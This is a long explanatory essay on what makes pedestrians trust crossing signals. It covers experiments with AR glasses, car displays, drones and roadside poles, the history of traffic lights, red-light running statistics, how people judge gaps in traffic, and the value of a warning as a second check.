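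Participants also disagreed about why the button worked. Nine thought the cars had stopped because the traffic signal changed, and they felt more at ease than the eight who couldn't work out how the button communicated with the cars. This fits the institutional view that a button is reassuring if people see it as part of a system that cars have to obey. Six participants worried about whether human drivers would cooperate with the glasses, which the experiment couldn't test because the virtual street had no human drivers.

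A familiar symbol was not enough to match the button when the system behind it was unfamiliar. Nine people found the zebra crossing stripes in the glasses familiar, and the stripes looked official enough, but the display that showed only the stripes still scored significantly below the button. Participants were still unsure whether the cars would give way and watched how the cars moved instead.

### Signals on poles and signals on cars

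If institutional backing matters, people might trust a roadside signal more than one on a car, because roads usually belong to a public authority and cars to private owners. Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023), in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, asked 731 people to imagine crossing in front of an automated vehicle, first without any signal and then with each of three new ones. Participants watched short videos made from still images and answered on a scale from 1 to 6.

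Two of the signals were external displays. One used bands of LEDs to show road symbols, and the other showed a cartoon driver on the windscreen who smiled, gestured and spoke. The third was a row of poles spaced five metres apart along the street, with lights and countdowns for both pedestrians and vehicles. The poles could detect people and cars, project patterns onto the road and, if necessary, stop a vehicle.

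Average trust was 3.36 without a signal, 3.88 with the LEDs, 4.00 with the cartoon driver and 4.05 with the poles. All three signals raised trust, but the poles' advantage over the LEDs was small, and their advantage over the cartoon driver was not statistically significant. For distrust, the poles had no significant advantage over either. The poles did better in the rankings, where 40.6% of participants put them first for trust and 47.2% put them first for safety.

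Even this modest advantage may have nothing to do with institutions. Unlike the displays, the poles could stop a car in an emergency, which is a good reason to prefer them whoever owns them. The poles also looked like public infrastructure but were a new design with no track record, and the survey questions did not cover who would maintain them or pay for an accident.

The interviews behind the designs give more direct evidence. Bonneviot and colleagues drew on 42 interviews about what pedestrians would need to trust automated vehicles, and one of the four groups of needs was physical and legal protection. One person wanted the law to settle who is responsible, to protect pedestrians. Another wanted roadside equipment that could take control of a car that had failed to detect someone. People evidently think about structural assurance when a researcher asks about trust, but the interviews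 don't show how much it affects them at the kerb.

The most worrying answers concerned a second scenario, in which a pedestrian is crossing in front of a stopped car when another car overtakes it. All three systems flashed a danger warning, and participants rated how much it would make them want to cross. The averages were 3.35 for the cartoon driver, 3.46 for the LEDs and 3.49 for the poles. Bonneviot and colleagues conclude that on average people would cross despite the warning, which they see as a sign of overtrust.

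The averages lie just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so the average participant leaned very slightly against crossing. But the answers varied widely, with standard deviations of nearly 1.5, so many participants must have said they would cross despite the signal not to. That is alarming if they took the system's presence as reassurance and paid little attention to what it was signalling. Participants trusted the poles most in this scenario and were also most willing to cross with them, which supports this reading.

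A more innocent explanation is possible, because the pedestrian in the video was already in the road and might sensibly want to finish crossing as fast as possible. Participants also said that the warnings helped them understand whether to cross, with averages of about 4.6. The question can't distinguish people who would ignore the danger from people who would run from it.

Another result suggests that familiarity also matters. Participants were more inclined to start crossing before an ordinary car had stopped (2.91) than before an automated one had (2.32). Adding a signal raised the score for the automated car to about 2.6, and whether the signal was on a pole or on the car made no significant difference. However, this comparison is limited because the ordinary car was the only one for which participants were reporting an actual habit.

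### A drone that resembles a traffic light

A signal can also look like an official one. *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (Zhang, Wang and Hoggenmüller, 2026) describes drones designed to hover near a pedestrian and indicate when she can cross. One version projected a green crossing area, red lines and a countdown onto the road. The other carried a screen with messages such as "safe to cross" on a green or red background.

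Eighteen people aged 20 to 34 tried both versions and a condition with no aid in virtual reality. The street was a 360-degree recording of a busy four-lane road. Participants pressed a trigger when they would have crossed, so they never had to step into the road.

Afterwards, eleven of them said they trusted the drones more than having no aid. Nine said the main reason was that the drones imitated a traffic signal, and one described them as "movable traffic lights". The projections had the highest average score on the trust questionnaire, but the differences between the three conditions were not significant (p = 0.056). With 18 people, a result this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence in either direction. It is also unclear what participants were rating in the condition with no aid.

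Perceived safety rose more clearly, with both drones scoring significantly higher than no aid. If the resemblance to a traffic light was responsible, as participants thought, it made people feel some of the safety of a traffic light even though the law did not back the signal. The cars in the recording could not react to the drone, and no driver had a duty to obey it. One participant said they no longer needed to look left and right. Three others used the drones to double-check their own judgement, which seems wiser with a device like this.

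One participant found the projections too unfamiliar to trust in such a short time, despite their resemblance to traffic signals. Zhang and colleagues still recommend that designers imitate traffic signals so that people understand the drones more easily. This is good advice for comprehension, but it carries a risk, because a pedestrian who sees a green light may assume that the cars have a red one.

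### Separating familiarity from backing

Most of these studies have the same problem as Anna's comparison of the light with the phone, because the signals with institutional backing were usually also the familiar ones. A two-by-two table of backing and familiarity helps find better comparisons.

| | Institutional backing | No institutional backing |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An ordinary pedestrian light | A driver's flash of the headlights |
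| **Unfamiliar** | A pedestrian hybrid beacon in a town that has just installed its first one | A crossing app on a phone |

(A pedestrian hybrid beacon is an official American signal that stays dark until somebody presses a button, and then shows drivers yellow and red lights.)

Anna's comparison runs diagonally, from the top left to the bottom right. Let F be the trust that familiarity adds by itself, B the trust that backing adds by itself, and I any extra effect of having both. Then

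trust in the light − trust in the app = F + B + I.

In Tran and colleagues' study, the push button led the best glasses by 0.31 points. That gap might come from familiarity, institutional backing or both, and some of it may come from other differences between a button and a pair of glasses. These effects can't be separated using this one comparison.

The bottom row isolates the effect of backing. The new beacon and the new app are both unfamiliar, but only the beacon has an authority behind it, so a difference in trust between them would be B. The right-hand column isolates the effect of familiarity, since neither the headlights nor the app has an authority behind it, and the difference in trust between them would be F. If people trusted the beacon on first sight about as much as an ordinary light, and much more than the app, that would strongly support the institutional view. If they trusted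 the beacon only about as much as the app until they had used it for a while, that would strongly support the learning view.

Real signals differ in too many other ways for this to be a clean test. For example, a driver who flashes the headlights has probably seen the pedestrian, while an app may not have detected her. A better experiment would use a single device. Researchers could give a random half of the participants plenty of practice with it. They could then tell a random half of both the practiced and unpracticed groups that the road authority has approved the device, maintains it and requires drivers to obey it, and tell the rest that it is a company's prototype. The device and the virtual traffic would be identical for everyone, and the researchers would record when people stepped out, how often they checked the road and what they said about trust.

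Such an experiment would need many more people than most of these studies had. If each person took part in only one of the four groups, researchers would need about 125 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of familiarity or backing of half a standard deviation. They would need about 500 for the same chance of detecting an equally large I. Only the survey by Bonneviot and colleagues was that big, and it didn't have participants cross a real or virtual street.

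There is at least partial evidence that trust can grow when signals have no institutional backing. In *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles*, Zou, Ogle and colleagues (2024) had 50 people cross a virtual road 27 times each. Some of the automated cars showed a yellow signal, meaning they would negotiate with the pedestrian, and others showed a blue one, meaning they would not stop. The researchers had invented these signals, and no law or public standard backed them. By the end, participants had significantly more positive attitudes to automated vehicles and significantly more trust in the vehicles' effectiveness.

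So trust can grow without institutional backing. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers had explained the signals to all participants during training, so the increase may not be due to practice alone. The study also doesn't show how much higher trust would have been if a road authority had approved the signals.

Even a perfect experiment on first encounters would not separate the effects of familiarity and institutional backing in ordinary life. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar propose that experience with the web strengthens institution-based trust, because people come to see the web as normal and its safeguards as effective. Anna could learn about traffic law in the same way. She believes that drivers must stop at red partly because she has watched them do it, and the same law would reassure her very little in a city where drivers regularly ignored red lights.

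Familiarity also depends on institutional backing. Anna can learn something about a light in another town from her thousands of crossings at home only if the two lights mean the same thing and somebody keeps both working. Common standards and public maintenance make that likely. Displays on cars are not yet uniform, and Robert argues that they will need a standard set of messages so that pedestrians can understand them without learning several systems. Until then, someone who has learned to trust one manufacturer's display may have to learn to trust another's from scratch.

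## How traffic lights came to be relied on

Traffic lights also began as unfamiliar devices with no agreed set of messages. Unlike most of the warnings tested in the experiments, some had official backing while they were still new.

### The signal outside Parliament

The first traffic light stood outside the Houses of Parliament in London. John Peake Knight, a railway superintendent, proposed it, and police began using it on 10 December 1868. Engelsberg Ideas' *How the traffic light changed the world* describes a 24-foot post with a red and green lamp and semaphore arms like those on the railways. When a policeman raised the arms, traffic had to stop and pedestrians could cross.

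Drivers often ignored the signal. Some didn't know what the arms meant or didn't care, and others understood "stop" but not the 45-degree angle that meant "proceed with caution". Pedestrians who believed the signal walked out in front of carriages that were not going to stop, so trusting it was probably more dangerous than ignoring it.

About three weeks after the signal was first used, leaking gas exploded and burned the policeman operating it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Chaotic Traffic From Horse-Drawn Carriages Inspired the World's First Traffic Lights*, the government then went back to directing traffic by hand. Engelsberg Ideas describes a slower end, in which the signal was repaired, broke down several more times and stood unused for several years.

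The signal failed despite its institutional backing. A parliamentary committee had approved it, the police ran it, and the Home Secretary defended it in the House of Commons. But this backing did little to change how drivers behaved, which was what mattered to pedestrians.

### Electric lights and common colours

Electric traffic signals began in American cities. Lester Wire, a police officer in Salt Lake City, put up red and green lights in 1912, and Cleveland followed in 1914. William Potts, a Detroit officer, added yellow in 1920, and from 1922 automatic timers removed the need for a policeman at every junction. Paris got its first light in 1923, Berlin in 1924, and London and Stockholm in 1925.

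At first, some American signals used green, yellow and red, and others used green, white and red. In 1924 a New Yorker complained that orange meant go and green meant stop. A national conference chaired by Herbert Hoover settled on red at the top and green at the bottom. A League of Nations conference agreed on the same order in 1931, and a convention in Vienna in 1968 led to worldwide rules, a century after the signal outside Parliament.

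Smithsonian magazine's *A Brief History of the Stoplight* (2018) credits the new lights with bringing order to the streets, and notes that US motor vehicle fatality rates fell by more than half between 1914 and 1930. Cars, roads and drivers changed too, so the lights can't account for the whole decline. Although the rate fell, the number of deaths rose steeply. Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), a history of how cars took over American streets, estimates that well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before.

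### Why people disobeyed

The best record of early distrust comes from Stockholm, where police officers worked the first lights by hand. Emanuel's *Controlling walking in Stockholm during the inter-war period* (2019) shows that many pedestrians had good reason to disregard the lights, which held back the cross traffic but let other cars turn into the path of people walking on green. Newspapers reported that pedestrians rushed in among the cars with no regard for the risk, and officials blamed poor traffic manners. City engineers knew about the turning cars when they planned to add a yellow light.

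In the late 1930s, one pedestrian wrote to a newspaper that it was safer to cross on red, because there were no turning cars to watch for. He thought the middle of the block was safest of all, with a clear view both ways. Other readers regularly made the same claim about red lights. Traffic stood still in both directions only during the yellow, which was supposed to last at least three seconds. When a newspaper had an employee time it at one junction in 1935, it lasted a second and a half at most.

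By 1937, Stockholm had had traffic lights for twelve years, but these letter writers still did not trust them. This is consistent with the learning view, since they had learned that cars came at them on green. However, people who write to newspapers are more annoyed than most, so the letters show why some pedestrians distrusted the lights but not how common this distrust was.

Pedestrians could also disobey signals for reasons that had little to do with distrust. Norton describes Americans who saw the street as theirs to walk in and resented any rule that kept them out of it. Los Angeles overcame this resistance in 1925 with a strict ordinance that required pedestrians downtown to obey the signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it ran a publicity campaign, and in the last week every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks on the new rules.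 Police then blew whistles at offenders, who had to walk back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. By the following winter, a reporter found that pedestrians had "learned to obey the stop and go signals".

These pedestrians relied on the signals, but embarrassment explains their behaviour at least as well as trust does. Where there was no signal, the same ordinance let them stop cars by raising a hand. Hardly anyone tried it because, according to the Los Angeles Times, "no pedestrian believed" that the cars would stop. The same law backed both the signals and the raised hand, so legal backing alone did not produce trust.

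A later British failure is a closer test of institutional backing without familiarity. Moran's *Crossing the Road in Britain, 1931-1976* describes the "panda" crossing, which the Ministry of Transport introduced at 45 sites in April 1962. When a pedestrian pressed a button, drivers saw a flashing amber light and then a pulsating red one, and the pedestrian saw the word "cross". Drivers were free to go when no light was showing, but many didn't realise this, and a half-mile queue formed at one crossing in Croydon. Many pandas broke down within hours, and nobody was sure whether a broken one became a zebra crossing, where pedestrians have priority.

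The government soon abandoned the panda crossing, even though the ministry supported it and the minister launched it. This suggests that official backing is not enough, but the crossing was also confusing and unreliable, so its failure is weak evidence of how people would have received a good one. The pelican crossing replaced the panda and showed drivers an ordinary green light until somebody pressed the button. It lasted because it was simpler, but in 1976 the government was still running television adverts to explain its flashing lights.

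### What protects a pedestrian on green

Today's traffic light has much more institutional backing than the panda crossing or the signal outside Parliament had. Its main task is to assign right of way, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City area's regional council. A walk signal tells pedestrians they can cross, and the red light shown to drivers helps make that true by stopping traffic.

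A phone that only forecasts a gap in traffic doesn't give anyone a reason to stop, even if better sensors make the forecast more accurate.

A red light has authority over drivers because the law requires them to obey it and because it means the same thing everywhere. A US rule in the Federal Register (2023) makes the latest national manual the standard for signals on all public roads. The law also binds pedestrians in much of North America and western Europe, but much less so in Britain. London's police tried to penalise jaywalkers in 1966, warned 5,000 people in the first month, fined nobody and gave up after three months. British pedestrians can still trust a green light because the law requires drivers to stop. The pedestrian's own duty mainly reassures drivers that people will stay on the kerb when the cars have a green light.

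Enforcement makes drivers measurably more likely to stop at red lights. Hu's *Red light running*, a summary of research for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a Philadelphia study in which engineers first lengthened the yellow light by about a second, which cut violations by 36%. Cameras then cut the remaining violations by 96%. Together these changes left less than 3% of the original number (0.64 × 0.04).

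The effect can also wear off when enforcement stops. In 14 large cities that switched off their red-light cameras between 2010 and 2014, the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes was 30% higher than researchers would have expected with the cameras on. The lights themselves had not changed, but pedestrians in those cities had slightly less reason to trust a green light and probably did not know it.

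### When the equipment fails

The most dangerous fault in a traffic light would be showing green to two conflicting streams of traffic at the same time. A separate device called a conflict monitor guards against this by checking the signals the controller displays. If it detects an unsafe combination, it overrides the controller and makes all the signals flash.

Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), California's version of the national rules, requires the flasher to keep working even if the controller, the monitor or both are turned off or removed. During flashing, nearly all green lights must go dark, and two conflicting approaches may not both flash yellow, the signal to go on with caution. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* is stricter about malfunctions and calls for flashing red in every direction, so that every driver has to stop before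 going on.

A made-up example shows why a second device helps so much. Suppose a controller shows conflicting greens once in 10,000 days, and the monitor misses one such fault in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a junction will show conflicting greens to traffic once in

10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million days,

or about once in 27,000 years. The real figure would be worse if a single cause, such as a lightning strike or a wiring mistake, could disable both devices. This is why the independence of the parts matters as much as their quality.

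The monitor checks only the lights, so it can't detect a driver who runs a red. It also doesn't flag a green light that lets cars turn across a crossing while people are walking there, because the rules allow both movements at once and require the driver to give way. Stockholm's pedestrians would have had the same complaint even if the signal had a perfect monitor.

A power cut can turn off all the signals at a junction. California law then requires drivers to stop before going on, so it is clear what they should do, which it wasn't with the broken pandas. But drivers can only obey this rule if they notice the dark signal, which is hard at night if the street lamps are out too. A dark signal is safer for Anna, who can see that she has no permission to cross, than for a driver who doesn't know the junction is there.

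| What goes wrong | Traffic light | Crossing app |
|---|---|---|
| It gives permission at the wrong time | The monitor catches conflicting greens and makes the signals flash | The pedestrian depends on whatever checks the maker has built in |
| It loses power | Drivers must follow the rules for a dark signal | Drivers don't know that anything has changed |
| A driver doesn't stop | The driver has broken the law and may pay a fine | The driver may have done nothing wrong |

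### How often the protection fails

Drivers often run red lights. Hu cites a count, published in 2003, that found 3.2 violations an hour at each of 19 American junctions without cameras. If the lights went through 40 cycles an hour, that would be one violation every 12 or 13 cycles. Many of these drivers probably entered just after the light changed, before anyone had stepped far into the road. In a 2023 survey, 81% of drivers said it was very or extremely dangerous to run a red light when they could have stopped safely, but 27% admitted doing it in the previous 30 days. Only 51% thought the police would notice, according to *Stop on Red Week*, an account of the survey by the local radio station WQIO.

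Red-light-running crashes killed 1,086 people in the United States in 2023 and injured more than 135,000. *National Stop on Red Week 2026* (2026), from Verra Mobility, which sells traffic cameras, cites newer IIHS data showing that these deaths rose 57%, from 711 in 2014 to 1,119 in 2024. All US road deaths rose only 3% between 2015 and 2025, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). The periods differ by a year, but red-light running clearly accounts for a larger share of road deaths than it did a decade ago.

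Few of the people killed in crashes caused by red-light running are pedestrians. AAA Northeast's *Deaths Caused by Running Red Lights* reports that these crashes killed 939 people in 2017, and that a little over 5% of them, or about 50, were pedestrians or cyclists. If the share was still 5% in 2024, about 56 pedestrians and cyclists died that year. TRIP counts 6,529 pedestrian deaths from all causes in 2025, so red-light runners probably account for less than 1% of pedestrian deaths.

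If Americans crossed at traffic lights 10 billion times in 2017, or about 30 times per person, then 50 deaths would mean a risk of one in 200 million crossings. The number of crossings is a guess, but even if it were ten times too high, the risk would be one in 20 million, which is still too low for Anna to have learned from her own crossings.

However, the calculation leaves out injuries and drivers who hit someone while turning on a green light. Some pedestrians are also alive because they saw a driver about to run a red light and waited, so the low death toll reflects their caution as well as the signal.

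Some people become more cautious when they think traffic lights protect them less. In Sisneros's *With police writing far fewer tickets, drivers are running red lights* (2026), residents of Long Beach, California, describe drivers who run red lights with impunity, and a dog walker now teaches clients "defensive walking". These are impressions rather than counts, but if the residents are right, it is sensible for them to trust the lights less.

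Pedestrians disobey signals too, and waiting time has long been part of the reason. In 1937 a committee of the US National Safety Council reported that pedestrians in some cities largely obeyed signals voluntarily, while in others most people thought it impractical to control pedestrians with signals. The Federal Highway Administration's *Where was the First Walk/Don't Walk Sign Installed?* quotes the committee as saying that unnecessarily long cycles encouraged people to disobey. A pedestrian who crosses on red after a long wait may still trust the green signal completely.

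### Looking before stepping out on green

Road-safety teaching has told people to check for traffic themselves, even when the light is green. In 1937, Stockholm's traffic inspector advised pedestrians to look out carefully for cars once the light turned green. Britain's wartime "kerb drill" had children look right, left and right again before crossing any road. The Green Cross Code, which replaced it in 1971, told them to keep looking and listening for traffic while they crossed. *National Stop on Red week*, from the University of Florida's UF/IFAS, reminds drivers that a light that has just turned green doesn't mean others have stopped, and tells them to look left, right and left again.

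It is less clear how many pedestrians follow this advice. Participants in the University of Michigan's virtual city looked at the cars much more than at the signal, but they were in an unfamiliar place with strange cars, and some of their crossings had no signal. They may have looked at the cars more than Anna does at a junction she has used for years.

### What a new warning could copy

The engineering of traffic lights is the easiest part to copy. A crossing app could have a second, independent program that withdraws "safe to cross" whenever the sensors give conflicting readings or stop responding. Its makers could explain in the instructions what a blank screen means before anyone relies on the app. Makers could also publish their apps' failures and agree on one set of symbols, as cities eventually did with colours.

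App makers cannot impose a duty on drivers to stop, because only lawmakers can create that duty and drivers have to know about it. Until both conditions are met, a new signal that looks like a green light to pedestrians risks repeating the mistake of 1868, when pedestrians believed a signal that drivers ignored. A device that can only forecast traffic would be safer if it looked like a forecast and made clear to pedestrians that drivers did not have to stop.

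An automated car with an external display is a partial exception. Its maker controls both the display and the brakes, so the maker can program the car to show "stopping" only when it is stopping, and to stay still until the pedestrian has crossed. That would give the display some of a traffic light's power to make its message true, without any new law. But it would work only for that car, and the pedestrian would still have to watch for a driver overtaking in the next lane.

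## The view that people should keep relying on their own perception

People who hold that pedestrians should keep relying on their own perception want them to look for traffic at every crossing, with or without a signal. A display on a stopped car cannot rule out a driver overtaking in the next lane, but a pedestrian who looks can see that driver.

### What a car's motion shows

A signal can be wrong in a way that a car's motion can't, because a software fault could make a display show "stopping" on a car that is not stopping. A car that has slowed down is also less dangerous than it was, whatever its driver or computer intends. At a braking rate of 2.78 m/s², a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 1.4 metres from 10 km/h.

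Pedestrians already seem to decide when to cross mostly from how vehicles move. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2020), Lee, Madigan and colleagues sent observers to six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich where people crossed without traffic lights. In 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle, they recorded no honking and only two drivers who flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture, while 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. The researchers also questioned 144 pedestrians afterwards, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, which analysed video of busy traffic, likewise found that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent".

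Lee and colleagues' observers could not reliably tell whether people made eye contact, so they may have missed some communication, though probably not much. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), 66% of 357 people said they usually seek eye contact when they cross, but in an experiment participants failed to detect the driver's gaze 87% of the time. Perhaps people look at the windscreen, see the car slow down, and take that as the driver's response.

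Gestures may be more common elsewhere. All six sites were on roads with a 50 km/h limit, and *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) notes that people make more eye contact with drivers on slower roads. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) found nods or hand gestures in 15% of cases, often to thank the driver or let the driver go first. A rare signal can also matter a great deal when a vehicle's motion leaves people unsure. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) cites research that attributes more than a quarter of traffic conflicts to a lack of effective communication.

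Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, compared motion with other cues. They showed 61 people aged 18 to 27 videos of a car that kept going at 50 km/h or braked to a stop. The car had a driver in some videos and none in others, and some of the driverless cars also had a text label, a roof sensor or an external display. In a questionnaire afterwards, over 95% of participants called the car's speed and its yielding important to their decision to cross, and over 65% said the same of text labels and displays.

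These answers are an imperfect guide to what people did, because the text label made no difference to when participants decided to cross. Their decisions depended heavily on the car's motion. They waited for the car to pass in 92% of the trials when it kept going, and crossed in front of it in over 90% when it braked. The display brought their decision forward by about a second, from 8.6 to 7.5 seconds after the car appeared. The braking car stopped after 8 seconds, so on average participants decided just before it stopped with the display and just after it stopped without the display.

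Some people might rely on a display much more heavily. Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, asked 153 people how they would cross at a zebra crossing as a driverless car approached. One said they would cross immediately when the car had no display, compared with 13 when it had one. The share who would wait for the car to stop and then cross in front of it fell from 41% to 30%. Participants also ranked a text display as more necessary than the car's movement, though they were reading about the car rather than watching it, which probably made motion seem less useful than it is on a street. Still, a faulty display would be most dangerous for people like the 13 who would step out before the car had slowed.

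Pedestrians can misread motion too. At the Leeds junction, 58% of vehicles slowed for other traffic and only 30% slowed for the pedestrian under observation. A car that has slowed for a queue may pull away as soon as the queue moves. In the virtual-reality study *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), participants took longer to tell whether a car was giving way when it stopped slowly. Participants in *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019) found unusual vehicle movements confusing. This may be why pedestrians generally read a vehicle's motion first and then look for an explicit signal to confirm it, as *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* describes.

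### How people judge a gap

To cross between moving cars, Anna has to estimate when the next one will arrive and how long she will take to reach the other side. *Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians* points out that she has to do this for both directions and keep updating her estimates as she walks. People also consider the weather, the slope of the road and the type of vehicle, according to a study of 281 people's decisions about crossing in front of automated vehicles (Coventry University, 2025).

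A car's time to arrival is its distance divided by its speed, but Anna can in principle see it without knowing either. A car of width W at distance D fills an angle of about W/D in her view. As the car approaches at speed v, this angle grows at a rate of Wv/D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(W/D) ÷ (Wv/D²) = D/v,

which is the time to arrival. Psychologists call this ratio tau.

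But the angle grows very slowly while the car is far away. If a car 1.8 metres wide is four seconds from Anna, the angle grows by about 0.8 degrees per second at 30 km/h but only 0.4 degrees per second at 60 km/h, because the faster car is twice as far away. *Wait or cross?* cites a virtual-reality experiment in which this visual growth largely explained why people accepted shorter time gaps when cars were faster. Safety requires longer gaps for faster cars, because they do more harm.

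The review *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) reports that people usually don't cross when a car is less than three seconds away and very likely do when it is more than seven. They can judge speed correctly up to about 45 km/h and distance up to about 65 km/h. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that pedestrians tend to rely more on distance than on time. Someone who treats 60 metres as a safe gap has 6.8 seconds to cross if the car is travelling at 32 km/h, but only 3.4 seconds at 64 km/h. Crossing a six-metre road at an average adult walking speed of 1.42 m/s takes 4.2 seconds, so the gap is long enough only at the lower of those speeds.

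Age affects these judgements. Stafford, Rodger and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information*, had 45 people walk across a virtual two-way street. The younger adults and the children, who were 10 to 12, chose gaps in a way consistent with using tau. People over 65 used it less and set off later. Earlier research they review found that children aged 5 to 12 relied more on distance than on speed, that by 14 children chose and timed their crossings about as well as adults, and that older pedestrians took about a second longer than younger adults to start.

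A one-second delay can use up nearly all of a pedestrian's safety margin. The 603 participants in *Wait or cross?* accepted gaps of 5.35 seconds on average, which would leave an average adult about 1.1 seconds to spare on a six-metre road. Someone who walks at 1 m/s would need six seconds to cross and would still be in the road when the car arrived. Older people often choose longer gaps to allow for their slower walking, but not always. *Wait or cross?* cites an experiment in which they made the same decisions as younger people without realising that their slower walking left them a smaller margin.

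Distraction can make people who usually judge traffic well cross unsafely. Butler, Lord and Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Perceptions of Speed and Risk*, built a road in a laboratory and pulled a foam car along it on a cable. They asked 85 people aged 70 to 90 to cross in front of the car, leaving the smallest gap they considered safe. Everyone crossed safely when they had nothing else to do. When they also had to pick white balls out of a jar while they waited, the car would have hit nine of them, and another eleven started too late and had to turn back. These 20 people had left generous gaps in the easier test, so they weren't simply reckless.

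In separate tests, participants overestimated their own walking speed by 21% on average. They also tended to overestimate the speed of a moving ball, which is a safer mistake. The foam car moved at 0.7 m/s, slower than most participants walked, so the crossing experiment tested attention more than the ability to judge fast traffic.

### Warnings about vehicles people have not noticed

People cannot see a vehicle behind a wall, however carefully they look. In *ARCAS*, Yehia, Byeon and colleagues (2025) tested an augmented-reality headset that draws boxes around approaching vehicles and shows arrows for nearby ones outside the wearer's field of view. A laser scanner at the junction tracks the vehicles, including those the wearer cannot see. On a university campus in Austin, Texas, a pedestrian walked towards a point where an e-scooter or a car would emerge from a blind corner. The researchers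 calculated how many seconds the pedestrian and the vehicle each were from where their paths would meet.

| Encounter | Pedestrian, unaided | Pedestrian, with headset | Rider or driver, pedestrian unaided | Rider or driver, pedestrian with headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooter | 2.75 s | 5.51 s | 0.69 s | 2.86 s |
| Car | 5.08 s | 6.42 s | 0.86 s | 1.98 s |

The headset doubled the pedestrian's time in the e-scooter encounters and added about a quarter in the car encounters. Results were similar when both people wore headsets and shared their positions, which brought the total to 180 trials. Some of the increase may come from pedestrians slowing down, because the measure divides distance by current speed, but slowing down is a sensible response to a warning. Yehia and colleagues didn't measure trust, and they used the same starting points and routes every time, so anyone who repeated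 a trial would have known roughly what was coming.

A pedestrian absorbed in a phone can miss a vehicle in plain view. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments on a Fixed Track* (Del Re, Certad and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Linz, Austria, in which ten people answered trivia questions on a phone while walking back and forth across the path of a wheeled robot. The robot stood in for a tram, so it kept to a straight line. When a participant entered a strip in front of the robot, an operator triggered a tram bell, a phone alert, both or neither.

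Participants stopped to let the robot pass in 3% of encounters without a warning and 18% of those with one. These figures exclude encounters in which participants wearing headphones got only the bell, which they had trouble hearing. When participants crossed in front of the robot, it reached the spot where they left its path 2.97 seconds after them without a warning and 3.41 seconds after them with one. This difference was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.10), but it was when participants wore headphones (p = 0.01).

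Certad, Del Re and colleagues (2025), in *V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians*, analysed walking speed in the same trial. People with headphones sped up by about 10% after a phone alert and by 2% with no warning. Without headphones, the warnings had no clear effect on speed, possibly because participants could already hear the robot, whose motor and wheels were at least as loud as the bell.

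The warnings seem to have helped most when people's own perception was weakest, although ten participants are too few to be sure. Certad and colleagues withheld the warning in half of the crossings, partly to keep participants from getting used to it, so nobody in the trial had good reason to think that silence meant a clear track. People who had received dependable alerts for months might look up less often, but the researchers leave over-reliance to future research.

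### What a second check is worth

Suppose Anna's phone misses 1 hazard in 100, and Anna misses 1 in 200 when she looks for herself. Out of 20,000 hazards, the phone misses 200. If Anna keeps looking as carefully as before, and the hazards that the phone misses are no harder to see than the rest, she overlooks one of those 200. The chance that both miss a hazard is

1/100 × 1/200 = 1/20,000.

With the phone as a second check, she misses a hundredth as many hazards as she would without it. But if she stops looking, she misses all 200, twice the 100 she would miss without the phone.

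Most people will fall somewhere between these extremes. Let m be the phone's miss rate, a Anna's miss rate without the phone, and q the share of the phone's misses that she also overlooks. If she heeds every correct warning, she misses hazards at a rate of m × q. The phone makes her safer as long as this is less than a, which means that

q < a/m = (1/200) ÷ (1/100) = 1/2.

She breaks even when she overlooks half of the hazards that the phone misses.

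| Share of the phone's misses that Anna overlooks | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (she looks as carefully as before) | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200, the same as without the phone |
| All (she has stopped looking) | 1 in 100 |

Anna can become much less careful before the phone does her any harm, but she loses most of its benefit long before that. If she overlooks 1 in 10 of the hazards the phone misses, she misses a fifth as many hazards as she would without it, instead of the hundredth she would miss if she stayed as careful as before.

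The figure of 1 in 20,000 assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that Anna is no more likely to overlook a hazard when the phone has missed it. Fog can break this assumption even if she looks as hard as ever. Suppose 1 hazard in 20 occurs in fog, where Anna and the phone's camera each miss 1 in 10, and that Anna misses nothing in clear weather. Her overall miss rate is still 1 in 200. The phone's can still be 1 in 100 if half of its misses happen in clear weather. But now both miss

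1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/2,000

of all hazards, ten times as many as before. A radar that works in fog would be a better partner for her eyes than a camera. A display on a car would be a poor one, since, as Yehia and colleagues note, such displays are hard to see in bad weather or low light.

A pedestrian and a warning can also miss the same hazards less often than they would if their errors were independent. The scanner at the blind corner detects vehicles that a pedestrian cannot see, and if the ones it misses are mostly in plain view, she will usually notice them. A warning's value as a second check therefore depends on which hazards it misses as well as how many. If a warning misses 1 hazard in 50 and the pedestrian overlooks only 1 in 1,000 of those, both miss 1 hazard in 50,000. That makes it a better second check than a warning that misses 1 in 100 when she overlooks 1 in 10 of those,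 because both then miss 1 hazard in 1,000.

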